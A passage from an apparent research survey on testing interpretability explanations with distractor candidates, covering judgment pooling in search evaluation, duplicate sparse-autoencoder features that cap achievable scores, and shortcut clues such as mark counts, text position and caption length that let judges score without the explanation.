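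To find those distractors, Minder and colleagues joined all the activating texts into one string, converted it into a single vector and searched for the non-activating passages with the most similar vectors. They call the resulting task "strictly harder" than one with random texts. That is probably true for a feature tied to one subject. But if a feature is active in recipes, news and poetry, the vector blends all three, and the nearest passages may not closely resemble any of them.

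Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI, has a setting for a similar search, according to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*. The setting also changes how Delphi writes descriptions. By default, the explainer is given only activating texts, but with this setting Delphi uses an explainer that is also given non-activating texts, to help it avoid labels that are too broad. Turning the setting on therefore changes both the descriptions and the distractors, and either could affect the scores. To isolate the effect of the distractors, a user would have to save one set of descriptions and score it with the distractors from each setting.

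For explanations, the largest measured drop in scores comes from edited accounts rather than similar texts. In Denamganaï's test, judges scored far lower when the distractors were altered copies of the true account than when they were accounts of other conversations.

People can do well with similar texts if the descriptions are good. In a test by He and colleagues, three annotators saw a description of a feature and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. With descriptions from the trained explainer, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 features, or 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because every distractor was a similar text, we can't tell from this score how much the similarity lowered accuracy.

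*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a study of document question answering, has a design that could measure how much harder same-topic distractors are than random ones. It gave language models a document containing the answer to a question, along with two or four other documents that were either on the same topic or random. The random documents were the same-topic documents for other questions, so the two sets had the same origin and similar lengths. Without this kind of matching, a judge might do better on random distractors just because they are shorter or easier to read.

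Similarity had a small effect. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 3.0 points lower with two same-topic documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four (p = 0.016 for both sizes combined). For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, the difference changed direction between two and four documents. The models could read every document in full, and Luo and colleagues had removed any that seemed to contain the answer, so a shared topic alone rarely misled the models. A judge with only a short description of a feature has less information, so similar candidates could reduce its accuracy much more.

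The same design would suit detection. Researchers would change only the non-activating texts and keep the descriptions, the judge and the activating texts the same. The random set would consist of other features' similar texts. Researchers should report the rejection rate separately, because balanced accuracy reflects only half of any change in it. If similar texts lowered the rejection rate by 20 points and the acceptance rate stayed the same, balanced accuracy would fall by 10 points.

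## What happens when a distractor is also correct?

When a distractor fits the explanation as well as the target does, a judge can reasonably pick it, but the test counts that choice as an error, so even a perfect explanation scores below 100 percent. Search evaluation has the same problem. Nobody can check every document in a large collection, so some relevant documents are never labeled, and researchers have spent decades measuring how much the missing labels matter.

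### How judgment pooling works

The first collections for testing search engines were small enough for people to judge every document against every query. Larger collections rely on judgment pooling, which the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluation workshops that began in 1992, has used to build its collections. It has four steps:

1. Several search systems each return a ranked list of documents for the same query.
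2. The organisers merge the top k documents from each list, where k is typically 100.
3. People judge whether each document in the merged set is relevant.
4. Every other document in the collection counts as irrelevant.

Suppose systems A and B each return three documents for the query "rivers that flood in spring". A returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and B returns 1, 4 and 5. People judge these five and mark 1, 2 and 4 as relevant. Researchers later use the same labels to score two new systems. C returns 1, 6 and 7, which are all relevant, and D returns 1, 8 and 9, of which only 1 is relevant. Nobody has judged documents 6 to 9. The table shows the share of each system's results that count as relevant.

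| System | Unjudged counts as irrelevant | Unjudged skipped | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/1 | 3/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |

C is the best of the four, but the usual rule ranks it equal to D and below A and B. C's results are good, but they differ from the ones A and B happened to find.

### Early collections and larger ones

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that the early TREC judgments had probably missed many relevant documents, which made recall look too high. But comparisons between systems still appeared reliable.

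*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier test that estimated how much a system's score would drop if the system were added after the judging. The test scored each system twice, once with all the labels and once without the relevant documents that only that system had contributed. The drop averaged 0.5 percent on one collection and 2.2 percent on another, no more than scores can change when different people do the judging.

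Buckley and colleagues found a much larger loss in AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news stories. Fifty runs (sets of ranked lists) had each contributed their top 55 documents for each of 50 topics. One run used search words from documents judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection, and it found 405 relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Without them, its mean average precision, a measure that rewards ranking relevant documents early, would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202.

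They traced the loss to the words in each topic's title. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the relevant documents in AQUAINT, compared with 59 percent in the older collection. Most systems rank documents with title words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, so they fill the top 55 places and keep out relevant documents that use other words.

Zobel's test would have missed this bias if the unusual run had not taken part. The average loss across all runs on AQUAINT was only 3.2 percent. Buckley and colleagues suspect a similar bias in TREC's collections of 25 million web pages. The evidence there is indirect because nearly all the systems searched for title words, and removing one system reveals little when similar systems miss the same documents.

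The bias from missing labels can only lower the score of a system introduced after the labels were collected. If a new system outscores the older ones anyway, its lead is real, but a new system that scores lower may still be better.

### Old labels and neural search

Neural search systems can match a query to a document that shares none of its words, so they might find relevant documents that older systems missed. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes relevance labels based on older systems' results unfair to neural systems. They used a 2019 TREC track that included both neural and traditional systems. They rebuilt the labels from the top ten results of about half of the traditional systems, scored the remaining systems with these labels, and compared the resulting ranking with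 the official one. They then did the same with half of the neural systems.

The table gives the agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau is computed from nDCG@10 scores, which give graded credit to relevant results in the top ten, with more for those ranked higher.

| Judgments built from | Traditional systems, documents | Neural systems, documents | Traditional systems, passages | Neural systems, passages |
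|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional systems | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Neural systems | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant result. When it was calculated using judgments from traditional systems, the ranking of neural systems was almost unrelated to the official one (correlations of −0.12 for documents and 0.00 for passages).

The comparison isn't quite even, because each task had only 11 traditional systems but 26 or 27 neural ones, so half of the traditional systems produced far fewer judged documents than half of the neural ones. Judgments from traditional systems also gave a less accurate ordering of other traditional systems by reciprocal rank, which suggests that the size of the judged set accounts for part of the effect.

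Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, found more reassuring results for TREC-8, a 1999 collection of about 525,000 documents. They ran three neural systems and two keyword baselines on it and merged their top 50 results with those of 52 old runs that had never contributed to the judgments. Assessors then judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 (4 percent) relevant. When the researchers rescored all 134 runs with the new labels, their ranking hardly changed (Kendall's tau above 0.99).

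However, the neural systems had no training on this collection, and two of the three scored below the keyword baseline. Stronger systems might have found more relevant documents. Although the average was stable, rankings on some individual topics changed a lot. On one topic, four new relevant documents moved a neural run up 53 places.

The two studies disagree mainly because their judged sets differ. In TREC-8, people judged the top 100 results from 71 runs, or about 1,700 documents per topic. Some of those runs came from people who refined their searches by hand, and these runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. Yilmaz and colleagues used the top ten results from a few systems. Missing labels seem to do little harm when people have judged many documents from varied and effective systems, but considerable harm when they have judged a few from similar ones.

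### Ranking swaps with a language-model judge

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the top 100 results of 11 search systems on four benchmarks. The systems belonged to six families, five built on different embedding models and one that only matched keywords. For each family, the researchers marked as irrelevant the documents that only that family had found, then checked whether any two systems changed places in the ranking.

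| Benchmark | Ranking swaps | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA, financial questions | 8 | 0.033 |
| TREC-COVID, biomedical research | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V, financial documents | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions, general knowledge | 0 | 0.008 |

Each benchmark has 55 pairs of systems. Nelson and colleagues do not say how far apart the swapped systems were, so some swaps may involve near-ties. They attribute the absence of swaps on Natural Questions to a larger overlap between the families' results. A family that is added late is at little disadvantage if the others have already found the same documents.

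### Skipping or judging the missing items

One remedy is to score a system only on documents that someone has judged. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) introduced bpref, which does this. For a query with R known relevant documents, each one the system returns earns 1 − n/R, where n is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above it, capped at R. The score is the sum of these credits divided by R. Unjudged documents do not count towards n, so ranking them above a relevant document does not lower the score.

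In the flood example, R is 3. C returns only one known relevant document in its top three, so its bpref is 1/3, still below A's 2/3. If C's list continued with documents 2 and 4 before any document judged irrelevant, its bpref would rise to 1. Bpref therefore needs long lists, such as TREC runs, which contain up to 1,000 documents per topic.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random until as little as 1 percent of the original set remained. The standard measures stopped ranking systems reliably when many judgments were missing, while bpref was more robust. But random deletion doesn't reproduce the gaps in real collections, where pooling leaves out the documents that the contributing systems ranked low.

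A simpler version removes the unjudged documents from the list and then applies an ordinary measure. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023) say in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* that this often overestimates a system, as it does for D in the example. Another option is to calculate the score twice, counting all unjudged documents first as irrelevant and then as relevant. The true score must lie between the two results, but they are often too far apart to be useful. C and D both have a range of 1/3 to 1, so this method can't distinguish the best system from one of the worst.

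Nelson and colleagues instead judge the new documents whenever they add a system. This removed all 19 swaps in their tests, but that result was almost guaranteed because the full set of judgments defined the correct order. The method is cheap because systems often find the same documents. Comparing 62 search configurations for a news service took about 766,000 judgments instead of 3.8 million and cost about $800.

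Using a language model to fill in missing relevance labels introduces labels that are sometimes wrong. On TREC-COVID, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 27 percent of items, although they ordered 89 percent of system pairs the same way. The order based on GPT-4.1's labels matched the order based on human labels for 78 percent of pairs on TREC-COVID and for 89 to 91 percent on the other benchmarks. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) warns that a language model may confirm its own ranking decisions when it judges relevance. If the same model picks the candidate in an explanation test and then judges whether a pick marked wrong was actually correct, it could count its own mistakes as correct.

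### New labels for an image benchmark

Beňová and colleagues measured how much missing labels can lower a retrieval score. On SVO-Probes, most captions have only one official photo, though a short caption such as "a man rides a horse" could describe many. People labelled the retrieved items for the distractor experiment, marking a match as correct if the caption could fully describe the photo. The table gives the percentage of the 100 queries in each direction for which a model's top result was correct.

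| Model | Finding the photo, benchmark labels | Finding the photo, human labels | Finding the caption, benchmark labels | Finding the caption, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10 | 64 | 8 | 54 |
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 76 | 16 | 75 |
| FLAVA | 10 | 72 | 6 | 62 |
| SigLIP2 | 13 | 75 | 21 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-FT | 12 | 70 | 13 | 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 12 | 80 | 16 | 90 |

The top result was correct for 6 to 21 percent of queries under the benchmark's labels and for 54 to 90 percent under the human labels. Most of the apparent errors were therefore correct matches that the benchmark hadn't labeled, though the models still made real mistakes on 10 to 46 percent of queries.

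The human labels also changed which model scored best at finding captions. SigLIP2 came first under the benchmark's labels, 5 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-Embed, but was 12 points behind it under the human labels. With only 100 queries, the 5-point lead could be due to chance. At finding photos, all six models scored within 3 points of one another under the benchmark's labels, but their scores spanned 16 points under the human labels.

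The human labels have limits too. Three annotators judged some of the lists, and their agreement was good but not perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A single expert labelled the rest. The labels are also not safe to reuse for a new model, which may find correct items that nobody has judged. If nobody had judged the items that only one of the six models found, that model's score would have dropped by 6 to 23 points.

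### Features that share a description

Labels are similarly incomplete in tests of explanations where a judge must find the source of a description. Only the feature given to the explainer counts as correct, even if the description also fits another candidate.

A description written for one feature in a sparse autoencoder may also fit others. Two features may respond to almost the same texts. A concept may also be split across several narrower features, which often happens when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations. For example, the autoencoder might have separate features for European rivers, floods and river names in addresses, all of which fit the description "mentions of rivers". A general feature can also exist alongside a narrow one. If there is one feature for rivers and another for the Danube, every text that activates the Danube feature also fits the description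 of the river feature.

Explanations of whole activations have the same problem. Two activations from neighbouring words of a passage about the Danube may encode nearly the same content, so a true explanation of one would usually be true of the other. Drawing distractors from other passages avoids most of these cases, but two passages can still be about the same thing.

Detection mostly avoids this problem. If a text is about a river but the feature is inactive on it, then the description "mentions of rivers" is wrong about that text, and the judge's error correctly counts against the description.

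### The ceiling for a perfect explanation

Suppose each of K distractors independently has a probability p of fitting the explanation as well as the target does, and the judge picks at random, with equal probability, from the candidates that fit. If M distractors fit, the judge picks the target with probability 1/(M + 1). Averaging over M gives an expected top-1 accuracy of (1 − (1 − p)^(K + 1)) / ((K + 1)p). This is an upper limit because it assumes that the judge never picks a candidate that doesn't fit.

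| Chance that a distractor fits | Pool of 10 | Pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 79% | 20% |
| 2% | 91% | 43% | 5% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

If each distractor has a 2 percent chance of also being correct, a perfect explanation scores about 91 percent in a pool of 10 and 43 percent in a pool of 100. A reader who saw only the 43 percent might conclude that the explainer fails more often than it succeeds. The pairwise win rate is much less sensitive, staying at 99 percent for every pool size if ties count as half a win.

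A low ceiling also makes differences between explainers harder to see. Suppose one explainer always leads the judge to a candidate that fits as well as the target, and another does so 90 percent of the time. With a ceiling of 43 percent, their scores differ by about 4 points instead of 10.

The average value of p is not enough to calculate the ceiling, because duplicates may be concentrated in a few concepts. If a tenth of the targets each had a 20 percent chance of matching any given distractor and the rest had no chance, the average would still be 2 percent, but the ceiling in a pool of 100 would be about 91 percent instead of 43. These rates are illustrations, and there seems to be no published estimate of the true rate for features. Researchers would have to measure it for each dictionary and each way of choosing distractors.

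### Closer candidates are more often correct

Distractors that resemble the target expose vague descriptions better, but they are also more likely to be correct. Beňová and colleagues found that between 47 and 70 percent of the items in the models' top-ten lists were correct matches. If a benchmark used such items as distractors without checking them, about half would also be correct. A perfect explanation would then score only 20 percent in a pool of 10, according to the formula.

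In *Hard Negatives or False Negatives*, Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022) found the same conflict in training. They trained ranking models to prefer labelled passages over unlabelled ones from a search system's top results. A ranker trained on results from RepBERT, a neural system, scored 9 percent worse than one trained on results from BM25, a keyword method, even though RepBERT had 15 percent better recall and so should have supplied more instructive wrong answers. Cai and colleagues attribute this to correct passages without labels, which the stronger system ranks higher and so supplies more often. They cite an estimate that 70 percent of one system's top-ranked passages were correct or highly relevant.

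Removing distractors that are also correct can preserve the benefit of a hard pool. In the earlier example with nine distractors about water, "mentions of rivers" scored 66 percent because the judge ranked two of the 49 other water features above the target. If those two are duplicates of the target, the description isn't at fault, and removing them would raise its score to 100 percent, while "something to do with water" would stay close to zero. If they are instead features for canals and estuaries, removing them would hide a real weakness in the description or the judge.

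### Should an explanation be specific enough to exclude them?

Someone could argue that these distractors are not a flaw in the test, because a good explanation should distinguish its feature from others. On this view, if "mentions of rivers" also fits a flood feature, the explainer should have written something more precise.

This reply is fair for split features. If the target responds only to European rivers, "mentions of rivers" is too broad, because it wrongly predicts activity on texts about the Amazon. "European rivers" would be more accurate and would also exclude the flood feature. Relabelling the flood feature as correct would remove the reason to write the better description.

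The reply fails for true duplicates, since any accurate description of what activates one also fits the other. Points are then lost because of duplicates in the dictionary rather than mistakes by the explainer, and an autoencoder with more duplicates would appear to have worse explanations.

Requiring every explanation to exclude every neighbour can also reward misleading detail. Suppose two features both respond to rivers in any kind of text, but the target's sample texts happen to come from news reports and the duplicate's from travel guides. The description "rivers in news reports" might help the judge pick the target. It would then score higher than "rivers" but be less accurate.

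Researchers also cannot decide whether a distractor is correct by checking whether it fits the explanation, because the explanation is what they are grading. If every candidate that fitted it counted as correct, an explanation as vague as "words in a sentence" would get a perfect score. They have to compare the distractor with the target without using any explanation.

For features, researchers can make that comparison by running the model on a large set of texts and recording how strongly each feature responds. Each type of candidate calls for different treatment:

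| Distractor | Response compared with the target | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate river feature | nearly the same on all texts | remove it or count it as correct |
| Flood feature | overlaps on some texts | keep it as a hard distractor |
| Danube feature | active on a small part of the target's texts | keep it if the judge can see how varied each feature's texts are |
| Lake feature | rarely active on the same texts | keep it |

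The Danube feature is a difficult case because all its texts fit "mentions of rivers". A judge that scores each candidate separately may give it the same score as the target, even though the description is right for the target and too broad for the Danube feature. A judge that sees both sets of texts can notice that only one set includes other rivers.

No natural cut-off separates duplicates from close neighbours. A strict definition of a duplicate leaves some duplicates in the pool, which lowers the highest achievable score, while a loose one also removes neighbours that a good description should exclude. Researchers can calculate the scores with several cut-offs and check whether the ranking of the explainers changes.

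If comparing every pair of features is too much work, evaluators can check only the distractors that a judge chose over the target. With 1,000 features and one choice per feature, each explainer adds at most 1,000 pairs to check. But the TREC studies show a risk in checking only the first explainers' pairs. When a later explainer is tested, the judge may choose duplicates that nobody has checked, and that explainer would lose points that the earlier ones kept. The distractors chosen for each new explainer need the same check before anyone compares the scores.

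## Can the test be passed without the explanation?

A judge can find the target without reading the explanation if the target differs from the distractors in some way unrelated to its meaning. Unlike unlabelled correct candidates, which make good explanations look worse than they are, this kind of clue can make useless explanations look good.

The clues come from the way researchers build the pool. The target may be longer than the distractors, always come first, or be the only fluent sentence among clumsy edits. Careful edits can leave clues too. Suppose a judge must choose the right description of a feature from these four:

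- large lakes in Europe
- large rivers in Europe
- small rivers in Europe
- large rivers in Asia

A researcher wrote one of the four descriptions and made the other three by changing one word of it each time. "Large rivers in Europe" must be the original, because it shares two of its three key words with every other description, while any two edited copies share only one. A judge could therefore pick the right description without seeing anything about the feature.

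### Marks that give away the answer

In fuzzing, the judge checks marked tokens against the explanation, and the marks themselves can be a clue. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small.

The code behind these runs marks activating and non-activating texts differently. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that text. In each non-activating text, it marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, including weakly active ones, rounded up. The non-activating texts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

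Chen tested how high a judge could score from such clues alone, using rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. The count rule rejects a text if it has exactly the number of marks that the code gives non-activating texts, and accepts it otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 96.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that judged the same texts with the explanation.

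This comparison favours the count rule, because Chen supplies the number of marks to look for. A second rule works without that number. It accepts any text that has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features under a preregistered plan. The rule scored 90.2 percent, and the language models scored 84.4 percent.

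| Rule or judge | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule, given the number | 96.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| Fewer marks than the most heavily marked text | 90.5% | 90.2% | 83.7% |
| All marks in one unbroken block | 92.4% | 91.3% | 73.0% |
| Centre token marked | 97.9% | not reported | 55.2% |
| Language models with the explanation | 83.8% | 84.4% | 79.4% |

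The Gemma results come from only 27 runs. The count rule clearly outperformed the language models there, winning 24 runs and losing two. The second rule's 4-point lead is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −13 to +17 points.

The centre rule works on GPT-2 because Neuronpedia cut those texts to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. The peak falls on the ninth token in 91 percent of activating texts, so that token nearly always has a mark. In non-activating texts, the ninth token almost never has a mark, because the code resets its random number generator and keeps choosing the same positions. With truly random positions, the rule would score 88.0 percent. The Gemma texts are 127 tokens long and the activation can peak anywhere in them, so the position of the marks loses most of its value as a clue.

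Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. A published version of the scoring code gave the same marks as Chen's reconstruction for every text and reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 runs examined. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version produced the original runs, but a different number of marks would usually have changed the order.

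The current version of the Delphi library has a similar problem. By default, it always marks the same position in a non-activating text, and only 4.3 percent of activating texts have a mark there. Rejecting every text with a mark at that position scores 97.8 percent on items that Chen built with a reimplementation of Delphi's code. Centring the texts on the peak makes this rule useless, but then a rule based on a second mark at a fixed position scores 99.4 percent. SAEBench avoids these clues because its detection test shows the judge unmarked texts.

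### A limit on what the marks can reveal

Chen also gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of any rule that uses only the marks. Let a be the share of activating texts that a rule accepts and b the share of non-activating texts that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of a and 1 − b, which equals (1 + a − b)/2.

A rule based only on marks amounts to a list of mark patterns to accept. The difference a − b is therefore how much more often activating texts have a pattern on that list. Its largest possible value, over all lists, is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of marks. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both kinds of text and 1 if they have no pattern in common. This gives the limit:

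balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV)/2

The best rule accepts exactly those patterns that are more common in activating texts, and it reaches the limit. Here is an invented example in which the only clue is the number of marks:

| Marks in the text | Activating texts | Non-activating texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | −40 points |

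Accepting only texts with one mark gives the largest possible a − b, 0.4, so no rule based on the count can score above 70 percent.

In each of Neuronpedia's runs, all the non-activating texts have the same number of marks, and only about 6 percent of activating texts have that number. TV is therefore about 0.94 and the limit is about 97 percent. The count rule reaches this limit.

The same calculation works for text length or any other measurable property, but it covers only the property measured. A small sample can also exaggerate the distance. If no two texts have marks in exactly the same places, the measured TV for positions is 1, even if the code chose the marks the same way for both kinds of text.

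### Did the judges use the marks?

A judge doesn't necessarily use an available clue. If the judges had relied on the number of marks, they should have been more likely to reject activating texts with as many marks as the non-activating ones. Chen found 613 such texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them 5 points more often than other activating texts from the same runs, and Llama 3.1 70B accepted them about as often as the others.

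Some evidence suggests that one judge, Gemini, used the centre token. It accepted activating texts with no mark on the centre token 24 points less often than those with one. For Llama, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant. These comparisons involve different texts, and those with an off-centre peak may be harder to judge. But for difficulty alone to explain the results, it would have to affect Gemini far more than Llama.

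Chen then removed the clues by giving each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length. The scores of the count and centre rules fell to about 50 percent, as the limit predicts. Llama had scored 86.1 percent with the clues, and its score changed by 0.1 points without them. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced the discontinued Gemini model, scored 2.8 points higher without the clues, though a quarter of its replies were unreadable. Neither result suggests that the marks had inflated the judges' scores.

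The study does not show that published rankings are wrong. For one pair of sparse autoencoders with a published gap of 3 points, removing the clues changed the gap by 0.4 points (confidence interval −0.7 to +1.5). However, Llama had not reproduced the published gap even with the clues in place. Another test ranked 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and again on newly cut ones, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers. The rank correlation was 0.73, and the test did not show that the clues had changed the order. Chen checked the test's sensitivity by adding an artificial clue, which raised the scores but barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

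The findings undermine the use of a fuzzing score on its own. The explanations score 83.8 percent, but a rule that ignores them scores higher on the same texts, so that score alone doesn't show that the explanations are good.

### The shuffled-explanation floor

Researchers can measure how much of a judge's score comes from the pool by giving it the wrong explanations. They run the test as usual, then again with each explanation swapped for another item's and the candidates unchanged. The second score is the shuffled-explanation floor. If a judge reads "names of chess openings" and still picks the correct candidate, a river feature, more often than chance, it is using cues in the pool.

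Denamganaï used this control for the lineups of true and edited accounts, giving each judge the evidence from the next conversation in the list. Judges had a win rate of 0.60 with the wrong transcript and 0.56 with the wrong explanation, where chance is 0.50. When the distractors were accounts of other conversations instead of edited copies, the win rate with the wrong transcript was 0.44, so the editing seems to leave a clue. For example, one true account described a "reality-shifting" adventure and an edited copy described a "time-traveling" one. A reader might guess from the wording alone which was the original.

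The floor, meaning the win rate without the correct explanation, ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 across judges and wordings. Both extremes came from one judge, the reconstructor of another model's autoencoder. Its floor was 0.32 when the true account kept its original wording and 0.70 when Denamganaï paraphrased it. With the correct explanation, its win rate on the paraphrased accounts was 0.72, so nearly all of that score came from the candidate pool.

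The floor has several weaknesses, which Denamganaï acknowledges. Unlike having no explanation, a wrong explanation can steer the judge towards a particular distractor. This may be why some floors are below chance, and it would make the correct explanation look more helpful than it is. A judge may also rely less on clues in the pool when it has a useful explanation. Finally, each conversation received evidence from only one other conversation, so the results don't show how much the floor depends on the pairing. Repeating the test with several random pairings would show this.

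A floor also reveals a clue only if the judge being tested uses it. In OpenAI's early simulation data, the five texts that most activate each neuron come first in the file. Chen found that predicting activity on those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. GPT-4's simulations, made without seeing the order, averaged 0.160. On the same data, Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. This low floor means that Jev was not using the order of the texts, but another judge might.

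A judge trained on a benchmark's own data is more likely to score well even if the explanations contribute little. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, the model reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them.

### Position bias

Language-model judges can also favour a candidate because of its position in the list. Denamganaï showed Qwen2.5-7B two true accounts of the same aspect of a conversation and asked which was correct. The model gave the account listed first an average probability of 0.69, and it chose the same account in both orders only 28 percent of the time. This is close to a worst case because both accounts were true, and the bias probably matters less when one candidate is clearly better.

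If the target always comes first, a judge that always picks the first candidate gets a perfect score. Randomising the order reduces that judge's score to chance, but a bias towards the first candidate still causes errors when a judge would otherwise have recognised the target. With two candidates, researchers can ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and either average the results or count a success only if the judge is right both times.

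| Judge | Average of both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first candidate | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always recognises the target | 100% | 100% |

The stricter rule exposes the bias but lowers a guessing judge's chance of passing from 50 to 25 percent. Denamganaï used it to check the distractors, keeping an edited account only if the judge preferred the true one in both orders. This stops bad distractors from getting through because of the bias, but it also discards false accounts that are subtle enough to mislead the judge. For the main lineups of up to nine accounts, Denamganaï shuffled the order instead. Trying every order of nine accounts would take 362,880 calls, but nine calls are enough to put the target in each position once.

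### Captions that a text-only model could reject

Researchers who test image-text models ran into the same problem earlier. Many of their early benchmarks used simple programs that replaced, swapped or shuffled words to create incorrect captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse."

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two models that never saw the photos. One scored captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and each chose the caption with the higher score. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, which saw the photos.

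These shortcuts also distorted comparisons between training methods. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model in the usual way and another with extra wrong captions made by swapping words. The extra captions raised accuracy from 68.8 to 94.5 percent on test captions made by the older methods, but only from 70.8 to 76.2 percent on the swapped captions in their new benchmark, SugarCrepe. They conclude that the model had mostly learned to spot the programs' mistakes.

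SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write fluent wrong captions and removed any that were actually correct. It then balanced the remaining pairs by matching each pair in which the two text-only models preferred the right caption with another in which they preferred the wrong one by a similar margin. Both models' accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

Other text-only models still did well on SugarCrepe. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) tested several, including relatives of the grammar model that SugarCrepe's designers had used for filtering.

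| Model | Sees the photo | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used for filtering | no | 52.7% |
| Two models from the same family | no | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | no | 79.5% |
| Caption model tuned on captions from the same photo collection | no | 82.4% |
| CLIP | yes | 72.9% |

Length was one of the remaining clues. Some of SugarCrepe's wrong captions add an object or attribute to the correct caption, which makes them longer. Udandarao and colleagues used text-only language models to choose the more probable caption in each pair. Each extra token lowers a caption's total probability, so this method favours short captions, and it was right for 92 to 94 percent of these pairs. When the wrong caption instead replaced one object with another, the best text-only model scored 71.6 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for CLIP.

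SugarCrepe's wrong captions are still hard for image-text models, as the comparison by Beňová and colleagues showed. Distractors can therefore be hard for the intended judge but easy to reject with a shortcut.

### Matching, filtering and shuffling

The strongest protection is to build the target and the distractors in the same way. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same marks, every rule based on marks did no better than chance, including rules nobody had thought of. Udandarao and colleagues likewise recommend taking right and wrong candidates from the same source. For explanations, this could mean using real descriptions of other features as distractors, all written by the same explainer, but researchers could then no longer control exactly which detail differs.

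Trying to match candidates can also introduce new clues. Chen tried to hide the centred peaks by joining four short texts into one passage, but each peak was then at the centre of its own piece. Predicting activity only at those four points gave a correlation of 0.496, about the same as the 0.476 that Jev reached with the explanation. Cutting new texts at random distances from the peak worked better, and predicting the centre token then gave a correlation of 0.003. Similarly, paraphrasing only the true account stops it from sharing its wording with the edited copies, but makes it the only candidate that sounds different. Having the same model paraphrase every candidate would treat them all alike, as long as someone checks that the meanings stay the same.

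Filtering is easier to apply to an existing benchmark, since researchers only have to remove the items that a shortcut solves. However, it protects only against the shortcuts they test, as the results on SugarCrepe show. It also makes the benchmark smaller and may remove some kinds of distractor more than others.

Shuffling the explanations leaves the clues in place and measures how much the clues help one judge. It works even if nobody knows what the clues are, but it misses shortcuts that depend on the evidence. Denamganaï found one in a test of whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The test selected its cases so that whenever the hint was the cause, it pointed to a wrong option. In the other cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, which was usually right. A judge that knew the correct answers could therefore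 often tell whether the hint was the cause by checking whether it pointed to a wrong option, without learning anything about the model. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, this shortcut has a win rate of 0.82.

Shuffling matches the hint with a different question, so the shortcut's score falls to about 0.50 and the floor doesn't reveal the shortcut. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges only on cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option, giving both kinds of case equal weight. Knowing the correct answers doesn't help on these cases, and the shortcut scores exactly 0.50.

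## Does finding the right source show that the description is true?

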